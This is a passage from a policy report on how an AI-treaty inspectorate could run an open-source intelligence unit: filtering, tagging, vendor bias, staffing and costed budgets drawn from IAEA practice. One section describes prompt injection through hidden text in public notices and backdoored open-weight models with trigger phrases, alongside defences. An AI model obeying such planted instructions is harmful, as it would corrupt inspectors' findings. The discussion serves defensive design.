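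The keyword list is the weak point. Parada and colleagues note that an experienced analyst chooses better search terms than a novice, but that a search still finds only documents containing those terms. In an AI inspectorate, a search for the Chinese term for "data centre" would miss a county notice that referred instead to an "intelligent computing centre" or a "big-data industrial park". Analysts would need to add new terms as they found them.

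*OSIS 2.0* (Skoeld, Courbon and Spence, 2018) describes how IAEA staff originally searched the internet by hand, printed pages to PDF and ran scripts to upload the files. In 2016 the agency began a project to automate more of this, and in early 2018 it launched OSIS 2.0, which its own staff had developed. The new version collects and formats files automatically and gives analysts a shared place to work on them. The designers left people to decide whether an item is relevant, how to categorise it and who should receive it.

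The IAEA's next step was to use machine learning, in which software learns patterns from examples, for part of the first two decisions. *The IAEA's Innovative Approach to Address the Challenges* (Schneeweiss, Stojadinovic and Baude, 2024), which Krawec cites in a 2022 version, lists relevance and classification among the tasks for which the agency was developing such methods. It is unclear when these methods came into daily use. In October 2024, Parada and colleagues described the relevance ranking and an automatic fuel-cycle classifier as prototypes, whereas Krawec describes both kinds of tag as normal features of OSIS.

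The size of the claimed gains is also unclear. Skoeld and colleagues say that automation gave analysts more time for analysis, and Schneeweiss and colleagues say that the new methods improved collection and review. Neither abstract gives the hours saved or the share of useful items that the software missed. An AI inspectorate should record both figures from its first day, because it could not reconstruct them later.

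### Tags for an AI inspectorate

An inspectorate could start with the tags Krawec suggests for her public database and add tags for the site, its power supply and its stage of construction, because a declaration would probably include these details. The table adapts the OSIS tags and adds new ones.

| OSIS tag | Equivalent for AI | Example | What the analyst checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | Country of the site and country of the owner | Malaysia; China | Which state has to declare the site |
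| Facility | Site number tied to map coordinates | A compound in Yiwu county, Xinjiang | Whether another place has the same name |
| Author or publisher | Publisher and type of document | County government, investment filing | Whether the page is the original or a copy |
| Fuel-cycle stage | Stage of the project | Registered, approved, building, operating | Whether work has really started |
| None | Companies and their roles | Owner, operator, tenant, supplier | Whether one company controls another |
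| None | Type and number of chips | 128 servers with H200 chips | Whether the number counts chips or servers |
| None | Power | 80 megawatts, whole site | Whether the figure covers one phase or all of them |
| None | AI model | Name of a model trained there | Whether the developer has confirmed it |
| Relevance | Relevance | High | Whether the item bears on a declaration |

The model tag would usually be empty, because building permits and tenders seldom mention what the machines will train.

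The database should store what a document states separately from what the software works out. The filing from Hubei in the previous section mentions 128 servers. If each server holds eight chips, that makes 1,024 chips, and at one kilowatt per chip they would need about one megawatt. Only the server count comes from the document. If the database kept just the power estimate, nobody could correct it after learning that the servers held a different number of chips.

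Once staff had filled in these tags, software could compare them with a state's declaration and list the sites that had no match. That comparison would have to run on a separate system that only staff could use. Staff could copy public items into it, but nothing from the declarations should pass back to the computers that search the web.

### Twenty useful items in 10,000

Pabian and colleagues write that only a very small part of what open-source analysts collect is relevant. When so little is relevant, even a good filter can pass mostly irrelevant material.

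Suppose the system collects 10,000 items a day, of which 20 matter. The filter catches 95 per cent of the useful items and wrongly passes 2 per cent of the rest:

useful items passed = 20 × 0.95 = 19

useless items passed = 9,980 × 0.02 ≈ 200

The analysts receive about 219 items, of which fewer than one in 11 is useful. Reading them at two minutes each takes a little over seven hours, compared with more than 330 hours without the filter. If the inspectorate skipped the reading and treated everything the filter passed as a lead, it would follow 200 false leads every day.

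Seven hours is one person's working day, or about 44 minutes each for ten analysts who cover their own countries. That is within the range Krawec gives for OSIS.

The inspectorate could make the filter stricter. If it caught 80 per cent of the useful items and passed 0.5 per cent of the rest, the analysts would receive 66 items and finish in just over two hours, but they would lose four useful items a day instead of one. The better setting depends on how many documents a hidden site leaves. If a site leaves four and the looser filter has an independent 5 per cent chance of missing each, the chance of missing all four is about six in a million. The misses would probably not be independent, though. Four notices from the same county office are likely to use the same unfamiliar name for a data centre, which could lead the filter to reject them all.

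Missed items are also hard to notice. In this example the filter discards 9,781 items a day, and one of them matters. An analyst who checked 100 discarded items at random each day would find one that matters about once every 98 days. Checking the items that scored just below the cut-off should work better. So should mixing 200 documents already known to be useful into the daily flow and counting how many get through. If 190 did, the true share of useful documents that pass the filter would probably be between 91 and 97 per cent.

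A better language model that wrongly passed only 0.1 per cent of useless items would leave about 30 items to read, which is an hour's work. People would still have to decide whether an item justified writing to a government, and explain the decision if that government objected.

### Evidence on automated analysis

Researchers in the nuclear field have been trying to automate this work for years. In the special issue of the *Journal of Nuclear Materials Management* mentioned earlier, Stewart, Lee and ElGebaly's *Automated Processing of Open Source Information for Nonproliferation Purposes* describes workflows for collecting, storing and supplementing open-source data and displaying it to analysts. In the same issue, Gastelum and Shead used neural networks, software that learns from labelled pictures, to infer whether nuclear facilities were operating.

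Several American national laboratories have since built more specialised tools. *Applying Natural Language Processing Techniques to International Safeguards* describes a demonstration of five of them by the Brookhaven, Oak Ridge and Pacific Northwest laboratories, and calls the existing process "mostly manual". One tool, NukeLM, classifies texts, another distinguishes between scientists who share a name, and a third extracts tables from documents. An AI inspectorate could use the second of these at once, since thousands of Chinese researchers have names that look identical in English.

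The most precise figure comes from a different task, nuclear inspection. The Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards* describes a tool that inspectors at EU nuclear installations train to pick out periods when something relevant may have happened. It can cut the number of events that need close review over a six-month period from 700 to 11, a reduction of 98 per cent. An inspectorate should not expect the same from open sources. A nuclear installation repeats the same operations for years, so the software can learn what is normal there. News and tenders follow no such routine, and anyone can write them to deceive.

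A lack of examples has limited image recognition. Parada and colleagues explain that experts have to label images by hand before software can learn from them, and that few pictures of secret nuclear work exist. The IAEA acquired 1,768 satellite images in 2023, up from 556 in 2017, but most presumably show declared facilities. Data centres should be easier at first, since companies have built many at publicly known locations. Software trained on those would learn to recognise large, openly built sites, but might do badly on a cluster inside an old factory.

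Language models can read and summarise almost any text, but they sometimes invent facts, an error known as hallucination. In January 2025 the IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna to discuss AI with its staff. Its summary of the meeting, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification* (2025), calls hallucinations "currently an inevitable feature of generative AI". It says AI already helps to identify and prioritise open-source items, but rules out letting AI replace analysts or recommend conclusions about states.

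The workshop favoured a method called retrieval-augmented generation for adding specialist knowledge to a language model. Software cuts the unit's own library into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When an analyst asks a question, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives them to the model along with the question. The model can then cite the documents it used. According to Parada and colleagues, this takes far less computing than retraining the model, and staff can update the library at any time.

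The search can return passages even when none in the library answers the question, and the model may then build an answer from them. This matters when analysts are looking for gaps. An analyst who asked whether a province had an unreported data centre might get a confident reply based on a document about a data centre in a different province. The unit would need to test any such system with questions that its library cannot answer, and count how often it correctly returns no answer.

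Tests by others in 2025 give some idea of the error rates, though companies have since replaced the models involved. OpenAI's BrowseComp, released that April, has 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web but easy to check. OpenAI's Deep Research, an agent (a model that can search and act on its own over many steps), answered about half correctly. People who tried similar questions gave up on about seven in ten after two hours. Later agents have scored much higher.

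A month earlier, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University had given eight AI search tools extracts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60 per cent of the 1,600 answers were wrong, and most of the wrong ones gave no sign of uncertainty. An inspectorate may have to show its source to the state it is questioning, so wrong citations would be a serious fault.

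Neither test measures how well an agent searches for something that may not exist. Every BrowseComp question has an answer, but a state may have no hidden data centre. An agent that always returned its best guess could do well on BrowseComp but lead an inspectorate to make a false accusation.

Small errors also add up over a long search. Bloomberg's reporters went from a loan document to a serial number, then to a warranty database and a model name, with several other records along the way. An agent that got each step right 98 per cent of the time would finish a 20-step search without an error about two times in three. The unit could require the agent to save a copy of the document behind each step, so an analyst could check the whole chain in minutes instead of repeating the search.

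### Tools made by the companies under inspection

The IAEA can buy software with little concern about conflicts of interest, because software companies do not usually run the enrichment plants it inspects. An AI inspectorate would have to be more careful, because American and Chinese companies make most of the best language models, and the same companies own or rent many of the data centres that states would have to declare.

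The first danger of using a model in a company's cloud is that the analyst's questions go to that company's computers. Suppose an analyst pastes in a building permit from Ohio and asks who really owns the site. If the owner is the company that runs the model, it could learn of the inquiry before its government did. A contract could forbid the company to keep or read the questions, but the inspectorate would struggle to check that it complied, and a court or security service might order the company to hand them over.

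The IAEA's practice shows how easily this dependence arises. In its *Development and Implementation Support Programme for Nuclear Verification 2022–2023* (2022), the agency asked donors for credits to process satellite images and run machine learning in Azure, Microsoft's cloud. This is an ordinary purchase for a nuclear agency. But Microsoft would be one of the largest owners of AI chips covered by an AI agreement, so the same arrangement would put an AI inspectorate's working files on the machines of a company it was supposed to check.

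Searching the web can leak information too. A government website can record which pages a visitor opens, and the plan to have China allow access from a short list of the inspectorate's internet addresses would make its visits easy to recognise. The unit could copy whole websites on a fixed schedule and search the copies on its own computers. A website's owner would then learn only that the inspectorate copies the whole site.

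Biased output is harder to detect than a leak. A model may describe its home country more favourably because of the law there, the company's choices or the texts it learned from. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models it tested. The centre is part of the US Commerce Department, so China would not accept it as a neutral judge. Testing for Chinese government narratives also would not reveal a bias in favour of the United States.

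A biased relevance score is more dangerous to the unit than a biased summary, because an analyst can compare a summary with the original but never sees an item at the bottom of the list. Staff could test the scores for bias by taking 300 real tenders and swapping the names, so that a purchase in Jiangsu became one in Texas and vice versa. Each tender's score should hardly change. If the filter passed 80 per cent of the Chinese versions and 60 per cent of the American ones, the inspectorate could correct that gap and report it to its members.

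A second model from a rival country would catch some of the items the first one missed, if analysts read everything that either model passed. But the two together would pass almost twice as many useless items, raising the daily reading in the earlier example from about seven hours to about 14. They would also miss some of the same items, because companies train their models on much of the same text.

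### Text written to mislead a machine

A state or company could also attack the tools through the documents they read. A language model receives its instructions and the document as one stream of text, so it may follow instructions placed in the document. For example, the owner of a secret site could publish a required notice containing a line that tells any AI system to classify the project as a hospital, printed in white on a white background so that human readers wouldn't see it.

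Some models are more vulnerable to this than others. The same American centre reported that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to follow such malicious instructions as agents built on the American models. Even a low rate would matter to an inspectorate, since an opponent could try many wordings on a copy of the model until one worked.

The best protection is to limit the model that reads outside documents to filling in the tags, with no ability to send messages, delete items or open the confidential system. The software could also take a picture of each page, read the visible words from it and compare them with the text in the file. Any hidden text found this way would itself be a lead. An older type of classifier, which only weighs the words in a document, cannot follow instructions. The IAEA's workshop recommended considering such smaller and more transparent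 models for sorting text, and noted that they sometimes perform better.

An easier attack is to waste the analysts' time. If someone used AI to publish 5,000 false notices about data centres in one day, and the filter passed half of them, reading that half would take over 80 hours. The unit would need to group near-identical items and read one from each group. Grouping would also stop an analyst from counting 30 news stories copied from one press release as 30 confirmations.

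*Combating Nuclear Misinformation and Disinformation*, a paper for an IAEA symposium, warns that deliberate disinformation could compromise open-source analysis, including analysis of scientific literature. Governments have also altered images. Parada and colleagues recall that a Swedish state agency once hid a government organisation's headquarters on aerial photographs by pasting trees and fields over the buildings. They suggest training AI to spot such changes and give experts a second opinion. An inspectorate should not rely on AI detection alone, because a forger can test a picture against the same kind of detector before publishing it.

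### Build, buy or borrow

The inspectorate could avoid sending questions to a company by running open-weight models on its own machines. Developers of these models publish the weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can download and run the model. The supplier could not cut off access, as Planet Labs did with its images of Iran, or suddenly change the model so that an error rate measured last month no longer applied. The IAEA's *Summary of the Working Group on AI for Safeguards Verification* describes the future of AI as "likely open-source", here meaning software that anyone can download, and says that the safeguards department may have to adapt its legal and procurement rules.

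Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba publish many of the strongest open-weight models, and running them in The Hague or Geneva would not remove any bias they acquired in training. A developer could also train a model to behave normally until a certain phrase appeared in its input, and ordinary tests would be unlikely to find this. Retraining the model on the inspectorate's own examples might not remove the hidden behaviour. The inspectorate could compare the model's results with those of a second model from another country and a simple classifier trained by its own staff.

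Building its own large language model would be far too expensive for a body of this size and would require a data centre like those it inspects. Building the database that surrounds the model is much more realistic. The IAEA developed its open-source capabilities with voluntary help from member states, as Barletta and colleagues describe, and its own staff later wrote OSIS 2.0. An in-house system lets staff decide how ranking works and show members the code, but it depends on the few people who wrote it.

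Borrowing falls between these two options. Examples include the European Commission's media monitoring tools, which the IAEA tried for its daily digest, and Taranis AI, which Skopik and Akhras of the Austrian Institute of Technology describe. Taranis AI sorts news items by topic, picks out names of people, places and companies, and groups reports of the same event into stories. An inspectorate could replace its cybersecurity categories with ones for chips and power stations. However, projects financed by the European Defence Fund have been examining uses of the software it grew from, and some members might object to a tool with military sponsors even if they could read all its code.

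Member states may suspect the software even if it works well. Director General Rafael Grossi has had to deny that the IAEA blindly follows "some mysterious AI platform", according to Citizen Portal. He said AI helped to filter and order sources such as scientific publications, and that inspectors drew the conclusions. An AI inspectorate would face this accusation more often, and a denial from its head would not be enough. It could log each item the software ranked, with its score, the model version and the analyst's decision, and let technical experts from any member state examine a sample.

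The inspectorate could reasonably build the database, the tags and the log in-house and borrow tools for collecting and grouping news. It could buy a commercial model for bulk work that reveals nothing, such as translating every tender in a country, if it checked samples against another model. It should process questions about a particular site, and anything involving a declaration, only on its own machines. The in-house model might be weaker than the best commercial one, in which case analysts would read more useless items each day. The inspectorate can measure that extra work, but it might never find out that a supplier had been reading its questions.

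## Staff and budget: what a small, medium or large unit would cost

Better software can reduce the time analysts spend reading, but an open-source unit would still spend most of its money on people. In *The Agency's Programme and Budget 2026–2027* (2025), the IAEA expects salaries and staff benefits to account for 74 per cent of its operational budget for 2026. An AI inspectorate would therefore need to decide which specialists to hire, and at what grade, before it could estimate the unit's cost.

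### The people

UN bodies grade their international professional staff from P1, the most junior, to P5, and employ support staff in a separate General Service category. The IAEA hires open-source analysts at several levels. It used one vacancy notice, *Safeguards Information Analyst (Open Source)(P3)*, to fill several mid-level posts. Another notice, *Safeguards Information Analyst (Open Source)(P4)*, describes a more experienced analyst who leads teams for State evaluation and the regular review of new items. An AI inspectorate could similarly hire most of its readers at P3 and a few people at P4 to combine the evidence on each state.

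According to *Satellite Imagery Analyst (P3)* (2025), imagery analysts at the IAEA study images, help to check states' declarations, join the working groups that prepare State evaluation reports, help inspectors plan visits and sometimes accompany them. The IAEA asks for at least five years' practical experience with images, while knowledge of the nuclear fuel cycle is preferred but not required. An AI inspectorate could likewise hire experienced imagery analysts and teach them to recognise data centres.

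Engineers who know data centres and chips would estimate how much power a site uses and how many chips it could hold. The IAEA's closest equivalent is the technical expert in *Senior Safeguards Analyst (Nuclear Fuel Cycle) (P5)*, who prepares and reviews technical reports, advises senior managers and mentors other staff. Machine-learning researchers would work out how large a model those chips could train in a given time, because an agreement may set its limits in computation, while tenders and permits mention only chips or megawatts. The researchers could also test the unit's sorting software.

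Linguists would search in Chinese and other languages and check machine translations. The IAEA treats Chinese as an advantage for its imagery post, but an AI inspectorate would have to require it of several analysts. Trade-data specialists would trace chips through customs records and company filings, much as the IAEA's *Safeguards Information Analyst (Nuclear Trade) (P3)* tracks nuclear trade.

The unit would also need an editor who takes no part in collecting evidence. The editor would read each draft finding, look for innocent explanations the analysts missed, and check how far the conclusion depends on guesses, such as eight chips per server. The IAEA budgets separately for a similar check. It has set aside €1.06 million for 2026 to evaluate its safeguards work, partly through independent reviews of State evaluation reports.

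### Time limits, nationality and pay

The imagery analyst's contract lasts 36 months, and the IAEA normally limits professional staff to seven years. The limit opens posts to more nationalities and stops one person's opinions from shaping a country's file for decades. But with the same limit, a unit of 21 professionals would lose at least three a year on average, and about five if people typically stayed four years. If a newcomer needs a year to learn the files, someone who leaves after three years does only two years of full work.

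The IAEA's limit on length of service applies to professional grades and above, so a support worker who runs the database could stay longer and might become the person who remembers old cases best. An AI inspectorate could also allow longer service in a few posts, such as the editor's. The IAEA sometimes uses one competition to build a list of approved candidates for later vacancies, and doing the same would shorten the gaps between analysts.

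Balancing nationalities is harder. The IAEA's statute puts competence first but also calls for staff from as many countries as possible. Many of the engineers who know large AI data centres have worked for American or Chinese companies, so hiring on experience alone could fill the unit with citizens of the two countries it would study most. The inspectorate could limit each nationality to a fifth of professional posts, or four of the 21. It could still find enough staff who read Chinese, because many people in Singapore, Malaysia and elsewhere do.

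Leading AI companies often pay experienced researchers several times a UN salary, which the inspectorate could not match. A UN pay scale leaves little room for exceptions, since a higher salary for one specialist would lead others to ask for the same. The pay gap should matter less for people who design cooling systems or grid connections than for those who train large models. To get expertise in training models, the inspectorate could offer two-year posts to university researchers, or pay a panel of them by the day for advice on cases that don't involve declarations.

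A unit can also borrow scarce skills through cost-free experts, who work inside an international body while a member state pays for them. Andersson's blueprint for the IAEA suggested two such experts, specialists in interpreting and processing images, for the early years. The United States also supplies junior staff through its national programme, and Brookhaven National Laboratory has advertised for an associate open-source analyst to work at the IAEA.

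Governments pay the salaries of cost-free experts, which saves the inspectorate money, but wealthy states can supply more of them than poor ones, and each government decides whom to offer and when to stop paying. It is also harder to trust that experts take no instructions from governments when a government pays them. An AI inspectorate could bar these experts from reading declarations and from studying their own country or its main rivals. They could safely build software, train staff or write the catalogue of traces that data centres leave. If the inspectorate needs a post permanently, it should plan to make it a regular one, because it loses the expert's knowledge when the donor's money ends.

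### The costing from 2000

Few public cost estimates exist for this kind of unit. The blueprint's estimate is unusually detailed but covers only satellite imagery. Andersson built a spreadsheet model from image price lists and IAEA data to compare three team sizes.

| Annual figures | Reduced | Standard | Enlarged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Investigations | about 80 | about 145 | about 190 |
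| Images | 121 | 244 | 297 |
| Cost of staff | $310,000 | $430,000 | $550,000 |
| Cost of training | $54,000 | $55,000 | $59,000 |
| Cost of equipment and its upkeep | $33,000 | $50,000 | $61,000 |
| Cost of images | $444,000 | $902,000 | $1,030,000 |
| Total | $841,000 | $1,437,000 | $1,700,000 |
| Share of the 1996 safeguards budget ($87.0 million) | 1.0% | 1.6% | 1.9% |

Images accounted for more than half of each total. They cost about $3,500 to $3,700 each, even after Andersson assumed discounts of 10 to 40 per cent for a large customer. That price included roughly 30 per cent extra for the suppliers' work in choosing and preparing them.

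Andersson concluded that staff numbers limited output. In the team of three, each person completed about 0.7 investigations a week, compared with 0.9 in the larger teams, because management and other routine work was split among fewer people. Adding a fourth person cost about $9,200 per additional investigation, and adding a fifth cost about $5,800. He thought the team of five made the best central unit.

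Andersson set a minimum of three professionals for an in-house unit and thought a smaller one useful only as a trial. For a unit that small, he called it economically acceptable to outsource all the work to an existing remote-sensing organisation. He worked for such an organisation, which may have influenced his view, but his figures do show that very small teams are inefficient.

The model left out office space, ordinary office equipment and general technical support, so the true cost would have been higher. It also assumed that member states would provide most of the training free.

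Andersson also estimated that a trial of three pilot studies over more than six months would cost $166,700, including $70,600 for consultants' time and $69,000 for images. A group of governments could run a similar trial on AI before a treaty took effect, using data centres whose owners agreed to take part.

### An estimate for 2026

The following estimate covers a whole open-source unit, not just its imagery team. It is illustrative, because many of its prices are assumptions rather than supplier quotes. It begins with three possible staff lists.

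| Post | Grade | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head of unit | P5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Editor | P5 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Data-centre and chip engineers | P4 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Machine-learning researchers | P4 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Imagery analysts | P3 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Analysts who read Chinese | P3 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
| Analysts for other languages | P3 | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| Trade-data specialists | P3 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
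| Database, purchasing and support staff | General Service | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| Total | | 10 | 25 | 50 |

The head of the small unit would also have to act as editor, and would therefore test findings from work he or she had directed. The unit would have two imagery analysts, fewer than Andersson's minimum for a separate team, so it would probably buy most of its routine image interpretation.

The next table gives the annual costs in thousands of euros. The staff rates assume an office in Vienna or a similarly expensive city.

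| Item | Assumption | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | P5 €240,000; P4 €205,000; P3 €170,000; General Service €90,000, with allowances, pension and insurance | 1,760 | 4,245 | 8,465 |
| Images | 150 per imagery analyst, at €800 each | 240 | 480 | 960 |
| Databases | Chinese company, tender and academic records; customs data; news | 250 | 450 | 700 |
| Computing | 2, 3 or 6 servers, at €100,000 a year each | 200 | 300 | 600 |
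| Translation | 400,000, 750,000 or 1 million words, at €0.20 each | 80 | 150 | 200 |
| Training and travel | €6,000 per person | 60 | 150 | 300 |
| Shared IT, security and building | 23% of all the items above | 596 | 1,328 | 2,582 |
| Total | | 3,186 | 7,103 | 13,807 |

The estimated price per image is based on the IAEA's budget. The agency's imagery section, which also analyses advanced fuel-cycle questions, has a regular budget of €2.94 million for 2026, and the agency acquired 1,768 images in 2023. If the section spent its whole budget on that many images, each would cost about €1,660. If 74 per cent went to staff, as in the agency as a whole, about €430 would remain for each image. The estimate uses a figure between the two, though the true price could be higher if donors pay for some of the IAEA's images.

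The computing line is based on a price of about €300,000 for a server with eight advanced chips, close to the figure per server in the Hubei project described earlier. Replacing the server every four years costs €75,000 a year, and power and upkeep add €25,000. The translation line covers human translation of only the passages that matter. The database figures are the least reliable, because suppliers negotiate prices privately and might charge much more for the right to show records to the state concerned.

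The 23 per cent for shared costs also comes from the IAEA. Of its €171.4 million regular budget for nuclear verification in 2026, €18.2 million goes on safeguards information technology, including security, and €13.5 million on services shared with the rest of the agency. Together these add 23 per cent to the cost of everything else. The percentage is probably too low for the small unit, since a secure network for ten people costs almost as much as one for 25.

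The totals seem realistic when compared with the IAEA's spending. The agency's open-source and imagery sections together have €7.5 million in the regular budget and would use another €3.3 million if donors provided it. Without shared costs, the medium unit would cost €5.8 million and the large one €11.2 million, so the IAEA's two sections fall between them. On this measure, staff would make up 74 per cent of the medium unit's cost, the same share as in the IAEA as a whole.

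### What changes the total most

If staff cost 20 per cent more than assumed, the medium unit's total would rise by about €1.0 million. Doubling the price of either images or databases would add about €0.6 million, and three more servers would add €0.4 million. If shared costs were 46 per cent instead of 23, the total would rise by €1.3 million.

How often the unit photographs each site could matter more than any of these. The medium unit's 600 images a year cover 150 sites four times each. Weekly pictures would take 7,800 images and add about €7.1 million, doubling the unit's cost. Each of its four imagery analysts would also have to look at nearly 40 new pictures a week. A cheaper plan would be to subscribe to frequent, less detailed images and buy a detailed one only when something seemed to have changed. If an agreement promised weekly monitoring of every large site, the unit would need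 a much larger budget.

Workload is another basis for choosing the unit's size. Suppose an agreement had 40 parties. Reviewing the United States and China might take two person-years each, and each of the other 38 states might take three weeks. With 44 working weeks in a year, the reviews would take about 6.6 person-years. The small unit has nine professionals, but one would manage it and about one more would be needed to read the filtered items. That would leave less than half a person-year for following up leads, preparing visits and testing the unit's software.

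The medium unit would have about 11 person-years for such work after setting aside its head, its editor and one person's reading time, so it is a more realistic minimum for a body that wants to investigate hidden sites as well as write annual reviews. The small unit would suit the period before an agreement takes effect, when there are no declarations to check. Growing from small to medium over three years would cost about €15 million in total if the middle year cost €5 million.

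### The same work under contract

Contractors could replace many of the P3 analysts, who do most of the reading, translating and routine image work. A P3 post costs about €209,000 a year, including its share of IT, security and building costs. The comparison below assumes that a university or research institute charges €130,000 a year per analyst and a commercial firm €200,000, with the contractor's own office costs included. It adds 10 per cent for checks and for overlap when a contract changes hands. Managing the contracts would take half a P4 post in the small unit, one post in the medium and two in the large.

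| Total annual cost | Small | Medium | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| P3 posts replaced by contractors | 4 of 6 | 10 of 14 | 22 of 31 |
| All work in-house | €3.2 million | €7.1 million | €13.8 million |
| University or institute | €3.0 million | €6.7 million | €12.9 million |
| Commercial firm | €3.4 million | €7.5 million | €14.6 million |

On these assumptions, contracting changes the total by less than 8 per cent in either direction. The medium unit would save about €0.4 million by using a university if its shared services shrank along with its staff, but almost nothing if the secure network and the building cost the same as before. Hiring a second institute to repeat half the work, as a check on the countries that matter most, would raise the medium unit's total to about €7.4 million. Cost is therefore a weak reason to prefer contractors, although they would make it easier to get six months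 of work in Korean or Arabic when a case required it.

Permanent staff also cost money after they leave. At the end of 2023, the IAEA owed an estimated €409 million in future health insurance for former officials, nearly as much as its regular budget for a year. It has set no money aside and pays these bills each year as they arrive. An AI inspectorate could avoid this by paying into a reserve from its first salaries onward, but its staff would then cost slightly more than the estimate shows. If it used a contractor, it would have no such debt, though the contractor would probably include similar costs in its price.

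### What governments already spend

The IAEA's open-source and imagery sections take about 4.4 per cent of its regular verification budget for 2026, before shared costs. On the same basis, the medium unit would cost €5.8 million and the small one €2.6 million. At the IAEA's proportion, an AI inspectorate would need a total budget of about €130 million for the medium unit or about €60 million for the small one. It might reasonably spend a larger share at first, before it has chip-tracking systems or many inspectors.

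The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, offers another comparison. DSIT, the British science and technology ministry, plans to give it £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, down from £66 million in 2025/26. At about €1.15 to the pound, £60 million is €69 million, nearly ten times the cost of the medium unit.

The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts its funding at $11.0 million and its request for the 2027 financial year at $28.0 million, which Congress was still considering in June. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), from members of Congress, gives its funding as $10 million, and a commentary by Lizzi Lee and Simon Hedlin in the Slovenian newspaper Delo gives $15 million. The large unit would cost more than $11.0 million (€9.6 million at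 about $1.15 to the euro), but much less than the $28.0 million requested.

These institutes test models and do not search other countries for hidden data centres, so their budgets are no guide to what such a search needs. But one wealthy government already spends enough on AI testing to pay for several open-source units. If twenty countries split the cost of the medium unit equally, each would pay about €355,000.

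### Who should pay

A new inspectorate would be tempted to rely on donations, because a few willing governments can provide money faster than all the members can agree on a budget. The IAEA depends on both donations and its members' compulsory dues, which fund its regular budget. It labels work "unfunded" if it can do that work only with additional money, usually from donors. For 2026, its open-source and imagery sections have €3.3 million of unfunded work, about 30 per cent of all their planned work.

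The unfunded work in these two sections is development, methods and support. The IAEA relied on national support programmes for the same kind of work in 2012. If donors stopped paying, the IAEA could probably keep up its daily reading, but its tools would become outdated. An AI inspectorate's tools would become outdated sooner, because the sites and chips it studies change faster than nuclear plants.

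Gifts also pay for some politically sensitive checks. The IAEA planned to spend €2.3 million from its regular budget in 2026 on monitoring Iran's commitments under the 2015 nuclear deal, and listed another €4.6 million as unfunded. One of its three inspection divisions has no regular budget for verification in nuclear-weapon states with voluntary agreements, and lists €845,000 of that work as unfunded. An AI inspectorate should not rely on gifts to fund its checks on the United States and China. If either country were a major donor, it could weaken the checks on itself by giving less, without openly objecting to them.

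A donor can influence the unit even when it pays on time. If one government offered money only for research on a rival's chip purchases, the unit would soon know far more about the rival than about other states. The same imbalance could arise if intelligence services chose what to report. A government could also pay for a database it already used, and learn from the unit's requests which records interested the inspectorate.

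Compulsory dues are not completely safe either. The IAEA's normal method would have raised the proposed budget by 3.8 per cent to cover rising prices in each of 2026 and 2027, but its members agreed to no increase. If an AI inspectorate's budget were frozen while costs rose at that rate, the medium unit would lose about 17 per cent of its purchasing power in five years, or nearly six P3 posts. Tight budgets also affect methods. The IAEA has had to keep its revised inspection planning within existing resources, and in almost all the states concerned, the expected number of inspections stayed the same or fell.

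Members may also pay late. In a statement on the agency's accounts for 2025, the EU called the rise in unpaid regular contributions "unprecedented" and warned that the agency could run short of cash. The unpaid total had reached €124.2 million, nearly a third of what members owed for the year.

An AI inspectorate could use compulsory dues to pay for the unit's permanent staff, image archive and reviews of the largest AI powers, and use gifts for software and training. Donors would pay into a common fund without choosing which countries the unit studied. Gifts could, for example, be limited to a fifth of the unit's budget, with at most a quarter of them from any one government. For the medium unit, that would allow about €1.4 million in gifts, including at most €355,000 from any one government.

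The inspectorate would also need a reserve. If a third of the medium unit's funding arrived late, the unit would be about €2.4 million short, more than half its annual spending on staff. A reserve of six months' staff costs, about €2.1 million, would cover most of that gap. Members could build it up over the first three years, while the unit was still hiring.
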